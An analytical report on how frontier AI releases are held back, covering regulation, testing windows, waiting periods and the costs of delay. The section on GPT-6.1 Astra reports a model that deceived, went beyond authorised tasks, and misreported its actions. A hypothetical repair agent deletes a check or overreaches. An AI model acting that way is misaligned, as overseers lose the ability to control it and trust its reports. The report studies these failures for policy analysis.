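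The Commerce Department's order came less than two weeks after Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. The two are legally compatible because the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that part of the executive order, and the department used its separate power over exports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this an escalation in the use of export controls. The department's order was in effect a release restriction, but it was imposed after the release and had no published test for lifting it.

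Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model only to vetted partners and shared their details with officials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that OpenAI called this a short-term step and warned against making it permanent. Nobody formally compelled the company, but its main rival had just lost two models overnight, which may have made the request hard to refuse.

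### State laws and a bill in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe any part outside evaluators played, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but no official has to approve a model before its release.

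New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition. Both laws therefore create a duty to report. They may still slow a careless company down, because it has to do the assessment before it can summarise it.

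The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has not become law. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would also require developers to hand over information, but a model that did badly in the tests could still be released unless Congress added a standard it had to meet.

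### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

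The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs it must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. The developer also commits to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to have independent evaluators test the model. It can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to reply before releasing the model.

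OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the Californian and the European rules. The framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The rules therefore require OpenAI to document much smaller disasters than those its Preparedness Framework was designed to prevent.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work more like a product recall than an approval required before release, and the Commission has not had them long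 enough to show how it will use them.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority used a different law to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks over privacy. As with the American export controls, the authority acted on a product that had already been released, using a power not designed for testing AI models.

### China

Chinese regulators can block an AI service before its public release. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process with its local offices.

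The technical standard behind the assessment sets numerical pass marks. A developer prepares at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions is unusual and sensible, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing almost everything.

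The approval process often takes months and has delayed products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of approvals came through.

However, the assessment mainly covers what a chatbot says, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. A skilled hacking agent could give acceptable answers to all 2,000 questions. The Measures also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent that broke out of a sandbox during research. China has shown that a government can hold back a model until it passes a test, but it has not shown that such a test detects the dangers that most worry testers in this field.

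### Whether companies or governments should decide

The case against letting companies decide whether to release their own models is that they have a conflict of interest. In CNBC's account, critics compare the present arrangement to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance. In the earlier calculation for the shop's repair agent, allowing no test failures was better than allowing one only if a bad release did more than about 13 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. If the true figure is 20, the strict rule is better overall. But if the company bears all the harm from a delay and only half the harm from a bad release, the bad release is only 10 times as harmful to the company, so it prefers the looser rule even if its managers are honest.

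The usual argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they know their models best, can act within hours and have held models back at considerable cost. Amodei describes Anthropic's delays as a way to set an example that pushes the rest of the industry to follow. Such delays are good evidence that a company can restrain itself, but little evidence of how often companies fail to, because outsiders seldom hear of a model that the developer should have held back and didn't. Amodei doesn't want to rely on example alone, and suggested in November that a new law could let the federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted.

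Governments also have distorted incentives. Officials get the blame for a disaster, while the harm from a needless delay falls mostly on others. If the true figure were 10 and a regulator felt only half the harm from delay, it would act as though the figure were 20 and choose too strict a rule. Critics of the Fable 5 suspension complained that it gave Chinese developers valuable time to catch up. A regulator may also be too close to the industry, or too hostile to one company. Altman said that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, the federal centre's previous director, lost the job after four days, at a time when White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. None of this proves that officials treated Fable 5 unfairly, but without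 a published standard, both Anthropic and the officials would have found it hard to show whether the treatment was fair.

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, and no outsider checks the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, and leaving the final decision to the agencies. Another federal body would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time and cost, though the research centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

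That would be a considerable improvement, and most of it would work for a compulsory check as well as a voluntary one. Companies should keep their own power to hold a model, since they can use it long before an official has read the file. Whether a model should also need someone else's approval is harder to decide. For an ordinary customer-service agent, the harm from wrongly holding more releases would probably outweigh the benefit. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power station, the company bears so little of the possible harm that its own judgement is a poor substitute for an independent one.

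## How long testing delays a release

Independent approval takes time even when the decision is correct, but how long it delays a release depends largely on when testing starts. A developer that starts testing on its planned launch date delays the launch by the full length of the test. It may avoid any delay by having the sandbox ready and testing checkpoints during training.

### Which work postpones the launch

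A developer can do some of the work before it has a finished model, but not all of it:

| Part | What takes the time | Can it start before training ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | Writing tasks, attacking the boundary, agreeing terms with outside testers | Almost all of it |
| Running tests | The length of each trial, the number of trials, the computers available | Partly, on checkpoints |
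| Analysing results | Reading logs, and deciding whether the model or the test was at fault | Partly, on checkpoints |
| Fixing faults | Retraining, new filters, repairs to the sandbox | Only for faults that show up early |
| Retesting | Repeating every test that the fix might have affected | Only for early fixes |

In a hypothetical case, the developer of the repair agent might need 15 days to build the sandbox, 10 to run the tests and 5 to analyse the results. It also needs 20 days after training to set up servers and write documentation. It builds the sandbox during training and starts the tests as soon as training ends. If the agent passes, testing finishes 15 days after training ends and the servers are ready on day 20, so testing doesn't delay the launch. If the agent fails, the developer spends 10 days on a fix and another 15 repeating the tests and analysis. It finishes on day 40,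 and the launch is 20 days late.

If the safety work ends $S$ days after training and everything else is ready after $R$ days, the delay to the release is

$$D = \max(0,\ S - R)$$

A faster test therefore helps only when the launch is waiting for the test. Halving the 10-day run would save no time for the agent that passed, but 10 days for the one that failed, because that agent goes through the tests twice.

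Charnock and colleagues point out that outside testers who start early may report on a version that differs too much from the one customers get, because a model can change a good deal in the last weeks before release. A sensible compromise is to run the full set of tests on a late checkpoint and repeat a smaller set on the final model, so that only the smaller set has to wait for training to end.

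A fault in the sandbox can delay every model due to use it. OpenAI's attack-testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still connected its training environment to the outside, according to Business Standard, and OpenAI had to patch them. Patching between models may not delay anything, but in September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models to deal with a hole in its network.

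### A test that takes 100 days

A clean run of $n$ trials rules out failure rates above about $3/n$, so a developer that wants to bound the rate at 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean trials. If each trial takes $h$ hours and $k$ of them run in parallel, the time is

$$T = \frac{n\,h}{k} = \frac{300{,}000 \times 8}{1{,}000} = 2{,}400 \text{ hours} = 100 \text{ days}$$

A substantial programming job could plausibly take an agent eight hours. If a test requires 300,000 trials of that length, running 1,000 at a time would take 100 days. Running 10,000 at a time would shorten the test to 10 days, but the developer would still have to pay for 2.4 million hours of agent work. If monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the agents and the compute budget is fixed, the 100-day test would take 120 days.

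More computers cannot make a single trial shorter. If a failure appears only after a month of continuous work, the test takes at least a month, unless testers can speed up both the agent and its test environment.

The 100-day estimate also holds only if the agent never fails during the test. An agent that fails once in a million jobs, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. If it fails once, the testers could extend the run to about 474,000 trials, which would take another 58 days. One failure in 474,000 trials gives the same upper bound on the failure rate as none in 300,000. But with the extension, an agent with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time, compared with 5% under the original rule, so the testers need to settle the rule for extensions before they start.

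If the developer retrains the agent after the failure, the earlier trials describe a different model, and the 100 days start again.

Testers can avoid most of this time if they know which choices are risky. They could save the state of a job just before the agent has to choose between correcting the refund calculation and deleting the check, then run only the next ten minutes. Running 300,000 of these shorter trials takes about 50 hours. The trials cover only the choices that the testers thought to save, so this method is better for testing known faults than for finding unknown ones.

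### How long outside testers get

Charnock and colleagues found evaluation windows that ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most tests, but outside testers often get much less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures, some of which appear below. They are a rough guide, because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, miclchen only spot-checked it, and many models have no published figure.

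| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

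Testing windows don't seem to have grown as the models became more capable. Britain's institute got no testing window for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

Testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can run existing tests but usually lack the time to design new ones, build a suitable scaffold or rerun a test that broke. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, and it gave no formal assessment. A short testing window can therefore end without a finding, which a hasty reader could mistake for a good result.

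An eight-hour trial can be run 9 times in three days and 84 times in four weeks if the computers run day and night. With 1,000 trials running in parallel and no failures, three days of testing would put an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000 on the failure rate, and four weeks would lower it to about 1 in 28,000. Most outside testers probably can't run 1,000 agents at once, so their bounds would be weaker.

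Developers also have little time to respond to the results. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found a serious fault, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it and test again without delaying the launch.

Longer testing windows take more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Deeper access can partly make up for a short window, because a tester who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer trials. Extra documents help less, since testers may not have time to read them. Giving testers access earlier is a better solution. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI need not delay any release by four months, because Apollo can work while OpenAI is still training its models.

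### Delays to training, internal use and release

Developers held models back for months before the present rules existed. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared misuse of the full one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, and released it the following March.

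The recent holds are mostly shorter, and they stop different things:

| What waited | Case | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, August 2026 | Two weeks |
| Training | OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | At most 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Training | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |
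| Internal deployment | Anthropic's new frontier models, for capability research only | 14 days each, under a rule announced in November 2026 |
| Release | GPT-2 | Nearly nine months |
| Release | GPT-4 | About seven months after training |
| Release | Anthropic's Mythos | About four months, February to June 2026 |
| Release | GPT-6 Astra | 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September 2026 |
| Release | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn after launch | Nearly three weeks |

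Few of these figures are pure testing delays. Measuring a delay requires knowing when the model would otherwise have come out, and developers rarely publish that date. OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's seven months turning the model into a product. Astra's 27 days run from OpenAI's first warning that the model might have Critical hacking ability to the start of a limited rollout, which AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI might have needed some of those days anyway. Still, the 27 days show that a developer can go from such a warning to a first release in under four weeks, less time than the 100-day test would take.

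*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's six-week delay as a delay to pre-training, the first stage of training, so the model does not exist yet. Press reports based on the essay conflict. Global News reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January, while Johnson's headline announced a delay for the company's "latest frontier model", as though a finished model were waiting for release. Anthropic used the time to put more staff on security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Separately, it pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

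Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pre-training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, which seems fair. The exact length of the delay still rests on the company's word, although an embedded evaluator such as METR could confirm it from internal schedules.

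A delay to training usually delays the release too, but not always by as much. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a fault that would have delayed the finished model, the release may be delayed by less than six weeks. Customers have noticed little so far, because Anthropic released two other models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Delaying only a model's release does not pause development. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos from 24 February, while its public release was delayed. During those months, the company could use the model to help build the next one. The delay also did not reduce the dangers of internal use or theft, which METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives as reasons to test earlier.

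### Waiting periods of fixed length

All those holds last until somebody is satisfied with the work or the safeguards, whereas a fixed waiting period ends on a set date whatever the tests show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. A waiting period is one way to do that, and it limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same.

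Under its own rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

The exemption is the easiest way around the rule. A program that finds mistakes in training code makes the next model safer and probably more capable, and Anthropic decides whether it counts as safety or capabilities work. The rule's starting point is weak too, because the wording doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint from a week before the end of training, which may be almost as capable as the finished model. Anthropic also judges whether a model advances the frontier.

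The waiting period may change little even if the company follows the rule honestly. If Anthropic would have spent two weeks testing a new model before giving it to its researchers anyway, the waiting period would overlap with the tests and add no time.

Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge the line between safety research and capability research. Tech Trenches complains that the essay doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14-day wait or records which jobs used the new model. With a system like OpenAI's Control Room, an evaluator could check the wait fairly easily by searching the records for jobs that used the new model too early. Deciding what each job was for would be harder.

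Amodei proposes a legal waiting period for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could lengthen. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The period would presumably start at the end of training, as in Anthropic's version. Global News notes that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Häggström criticises him for not adopting the longer wait without a guarantee that rivals will do the same.

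A developer could try to avoid the longer wait by releasing a series of models, none of them "significantly" better than the last. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

Anna Wang's broader proposal would make developers wait before using a new model internally, for 10 days at first and eventually for 90. This makes it less important to decide whether a project counts as safety research. However, developers would still have to run the model to test it, and one could give it to hundreds of employees and describe their ordinary work as a test. The rule would need to limit who may run the model and for what purpose. It would also need a starting date that is hard to manipulate. One option is the day the developer gives an evaluator a hash of the final weights.

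The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a much longer wait of nine months. In that time, a developer could train another model with the help of its older ones, so several models might be waiting at once. The developer could also keep using any model just below the level at which the rule applies. In AI Futures Notes, the preferred approach is for developers to publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research. The developer would then have a reason to hurry, and the length of the wait would depend on how soon it was willing to release the model.

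### How far the field moves during a delay

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its September 2026 figures, the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a delay of $d$ days corresponds to $14d/365$ points:

| Delay | Days | Points of progress |
|---|---|---|
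| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 | 0.5 |
| Astra, from warning to rollout | 27 | 1.0 |
| 20 business days for outside testers | 28 | 1.1 |
| Delay to Anthropic's pre-training | 42 | 1.6 |
| Amodei's proposed minimum | 60 | 2.3 |
| Amodei's upper figure, and Wang's | 90 | 3.5 |
| The 100-day test | 100 | 3.8 |
| The AI Futures Project's period | About 274 | 10.5 |

The table shows how much the rest of the field would gain if one developer paused and the others kept up their recent pace. Openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or 4.7 points. A leading developer that held a model for 90 days would therefore probably still release it before an open model caught up. If it held the model for nine months, open models of similar ability might already have been available for about five months. The estimate is rough because some developers train their models on the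 answers of released closed models, which they couldn't do with a model on hold.

Rivals with closed models are closer behind the leader than those with open models. If the leader is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

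A waiting period like Anthropic's costs a developer less than its length suggests, since researchers can go on working with the previous model. If the new model would make their research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days sets them back by

$$L = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought around 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI. That increase built up over several models, so a single new model probably adds much less. If a new model made research 20% faster ($s$ = 1.2), a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back a little over two days, and a 90-day wait would set it back 15 days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same waits would set Anthropic back 7 and 45 days.

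Häggström considers Anthropic's rule hopelessly inadequate, even though his estimate of the delay it would cause is generous. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the 14-day wait for each one, so the waits add 6 × 14 = 84 days. If each new model made research 20% faster and Anthropic's researchers kept working with the old one during each wait, the six waits would add only 14 days.

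## The case for and against holding a model back

Häggström wants longer delays. Whether he is right depends on how much harm a delay prevents and how much it causes, and both depend on what the developer withholds and from whom.

### Four ways to withhold a model

A developer that holds a model back may abandon it, keep it for its own staff, share it with selected outsiders, or release it to everyone with some of its abilities blocked.

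| Form | Who can use the model | Example from 2026 | How harm can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | No customers; the developer abandons this version | GPT-6.1 Astra | Someone steals the weights |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Mythos, from February to April | The model misbehaves on the company's own systems |
| Selected users | Outside organisations the developer has chosen | Claude Mythos Preview, from April | Someone misuses an authorised login |
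| Blocked abilities | The public, for most tasks | GPT-6 Astra, for advanced hacking | Someone gets around the block |

Giving a model only to selected users at first lets defenders of computer systems look for flaws before attackers have the same tool. After trying Fable, the related model that Anthropic released to the public, an analyst wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the cautious roll-out of Mythos was justified because the models were plausibly better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

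Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Anthropic also described Mythos as very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before a general release, according to *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*. A company loses less by withholding a model it can't yet sell at a profit. Amodei counts the Mythos delay among the choices that cost Anthropic most. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that those choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

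A developer can block some of a model's abilities and still keep most of its benefits. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use its full ability. The filters that block abilities add to running costs, and Amodei said Anthropic's bioweapon filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

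Deciding what to block is a harder problem. An owner and a thief might use identical words to ask a model to find a security flaw in an online shop's refund code. In *AI #173*, thezvi objected that Fable's filters either let similar requests through or take away much of the model's ability to program.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson quotes him as saying that this pushed back "some model launches", without saying how many. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that the company continued to update Mythos and Fable in the meantime. Customers therefore kept the models they already used while going without whatever the new ones would have added.

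### What GPT-6.1 Astra got wrong

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe.

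Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

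The repair agent could face the same conflict. Suppose it has permission to change the refund code but finds the bug in a payment library that other programs use. A lazy agent would stop there, while an overreaching one would edit the library and may break the other programs. The owner would probably want the agent to explain the problem and ask permission, but if training rewards only finished repairs, the agent learns that asking earns no reward. Training an agent to be less lazy can therefore make it overreach more, and the reverse, so developers need to test for both.

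The inaccurate reports are harder to excuse. An agent can work persistently and still report its actions accurately, so this failure alone was a good reason to hold the model back.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause of the deception, build later GPT-6 models on the same base, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Because OpenAI is keeping the base model, the hold probably wasted much less work than "cancelled" suggests.

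### The argument for holding a model

The argument for holding a model back has four premises:

- The tests have found a real danger.
- The developer can use the delay to reduce it.
- The harm avoided is greater than the benefit people lose while they wait.
- Nobody else causes the same harm in the meantime.

Outsiders can check very little of the case for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI named the kinds of failure but gave no rates. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices.

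### Whether the danger is real

A strict test will hold back many models that are safe enough. The repair-agent rule that allows no failures in 300 jobs stops 95.1% of bad agents and 25.9% of good ones. If one agent in ten is bad, the chance that a held agent is bad is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.951}{0.1 \times 0.951 + 0.9 \times 0.259} \approx 29\%$$

About seven in ten holds would therefore be false holds. The rule could still be right if a bad release does enough harm, but before committing to a long delay, a developer should investigate a failed test rather than just rerun it until the model passes.

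The standards may also be wrong. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that research alone might take decades to produce mature ones. He suggested that companies adopt imperfect rules early and keep revising them. A developer that does this will hold some models unnecessarily, which is tolerable if it learns from the mistakes. To learn from them, it has to keep testing held models, even after moving on to its next model, and record which holds were unnecessary.

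Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, finds it peculiar that anyone debates holding a model back, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should knowingly sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well for a fault the developer has confirmed. But a carmaker can measure how often the brakes fail, and Baronchelli admits that OpenAI's published information doesn't show how likely this model was to do harm.

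Tests can also underestimate a danger. Baronchelli's research found that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how a group will behave, and that the group's size can change the outcome. If GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits while working alone, a large group of copies might have done worse.

### Whether the delay produces a fix

Some faults appear only after many people start using a model. By 2024 OpenAI had decided that the best way to reach a safe future was to get its technology to many people, so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI had badly underestimated "calculator hacking" before release, which supports part of this view.

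The usual reply is that gradual release also leaves less time to prepare for dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* describes critics who argued in 2023 that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by bringing dangerous AI closer. The strength of this argument depends on how much a release speeds up the field, which nobody has measured well. The tests had already found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, so OpenAI didn't need the public to find them. A public release might have shown how often the faults occur in ordinary work, but a small trial with informed users could have shown that with less risk.

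A developer also needs something useful to do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet deceive or hack well enough for anyone to study how to prevent it. He compares doing that research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show these faults, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That seems plausible, but a six-week delay may not help in proportion.

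Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed its faults may leave the underlying problem in place. OpenAI plans to reward the right behaviour in training, so its testers will need scenarios that the model has never seen. If the retrained model does much better on the old tests than on the new ones, it has mostly learned to pass the old tests.

A pause in training can slow safety research too. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped many of its research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests the pause had interrupted some of it. Holding back a finished model avoids this problem if researchers can still study the model in a secure sandbox.

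### What people lose while they wait

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying AI will let people die who could have been saved, and those deaths are as real as deaths from an AI accident.

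A hold on one model costs much less than that, because researchers still have the previous one. If the new model would make medical research 5% faster, a 75-day hold would set the research back by

$$75 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.05}\right) \approx 3.6 \text{ days}$$

That could still mean many deaths if the research leads to an important treatment, but it is far less than 75 days. The developer could reduce the loss further by giving medical researchers early access. Filters could be worse for medicine than holds, because a hold ends, while a filter that cannot distinguish vaccine research from weapons research hinders vaccine research for as long as it remains in place. Anthropic's filters stop scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons.

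The loss to defenders may be more serious. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If a developer withholds a model that is good at hacking, programmers can't use it to find flaws in their own code, while attackers keep using the tools they already have.

With Mythos, Anthropic gave selected organisations access first. This is better than keeping the model from everyone, but it favours organisations the developer already knows. A small online shop is unlikely to get early access, although it may benefit if the programmers who maintain its software do.

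### Rivals, open models and the developer's own staff

Holding a model back achieves less if another company sells one that is equally dangerous. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, whatever its rivals did. Its revised policy, adopted in February, no longer commits it to do so, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The company therefore chose its later delays case by case.

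The strength of the objection about rivals depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants to make a weapon can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so withholding one model helps little when an equally capable open model is already available. But a model that deceives its users mainly harms those users and the people their work affects, so customers who switch to a rival's model without that fault are safer. The objection is therefore fairly weak for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of its behaviour, and much stronger for a model withheld because of its hacking skill.

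The most common version of the objection concerns China. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to restrain China, so American developers have time for reasonable precautions. Both agree that a short hold doesn't give up the lead, though a pause of a year or more by the Americans alone might.

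The developer's own staff may also keep using a model that the public can't use, which gives the company an advantage over everyone else. Altman considers the concentration of power in one company or country one of the two main ways AI could go catastrophically wrong, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A long hold with unrestricted internal use could increase that danger.

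Holding back a model's release does not address the danger it poses inside the company. The company can address that danger by restricting internal use too, as Anthropic did with one frontier model in 2026, but this burdens it more than a release hold alone.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model might cause an accident that does $50 billion of harm. A fix that lowers the chance of this by 1.5 percentage points is worth 1.5% of $50 billion, or $750 million. Each day without the model costs its users $10 million in lost benefits.

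If $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of harm, $H$ is the size of the harm and $b$ is the benefit lost each day, the longest hold that pays for itself is

$$d = \frac{\Delta p \times H}{b} = \frac{0.015 \times 50{,}000}{10} = 75 \text{ days}$$

with the money in millions of dollars. This is a limit and not a target. If the fix is ready after 30 days, releasing the model then leaves a net gain of 450 million dollars. If the developer waits until day 75, the gain is zero.

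By the same figures, another day spent improving the fix is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 0.02 percentage points, because 0.02% of 50 billion is 10 million.

Now suppose a rival's model can serve half the users equally well while they wait. The loss falls to 5 million dollars a day. But the rival's model isn't perfectly safe, and its extra users add half a percentage point to the chance of the same accident. This reduces the gain from the hold by 250 million dollars, to 500 million. The limit still rises, to 100 days, because the daily loss falls by half and the gain by only a third.

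| What changes in the original example | Longest hold that pays for itself |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 days |
| A rival serves half the users and adds no risk | 150 days |
| The rival adds 0.5 points of risk | 100 days |
| The rival adds 1 point of risk | 50 days |
| The rival adds 1.5 points of risk | No hold is worthwhile |
| No rival, but only a 29% chance that the fault is real | 22 days |
| No rival, and the harm is 500 billion dollars | 750 days |

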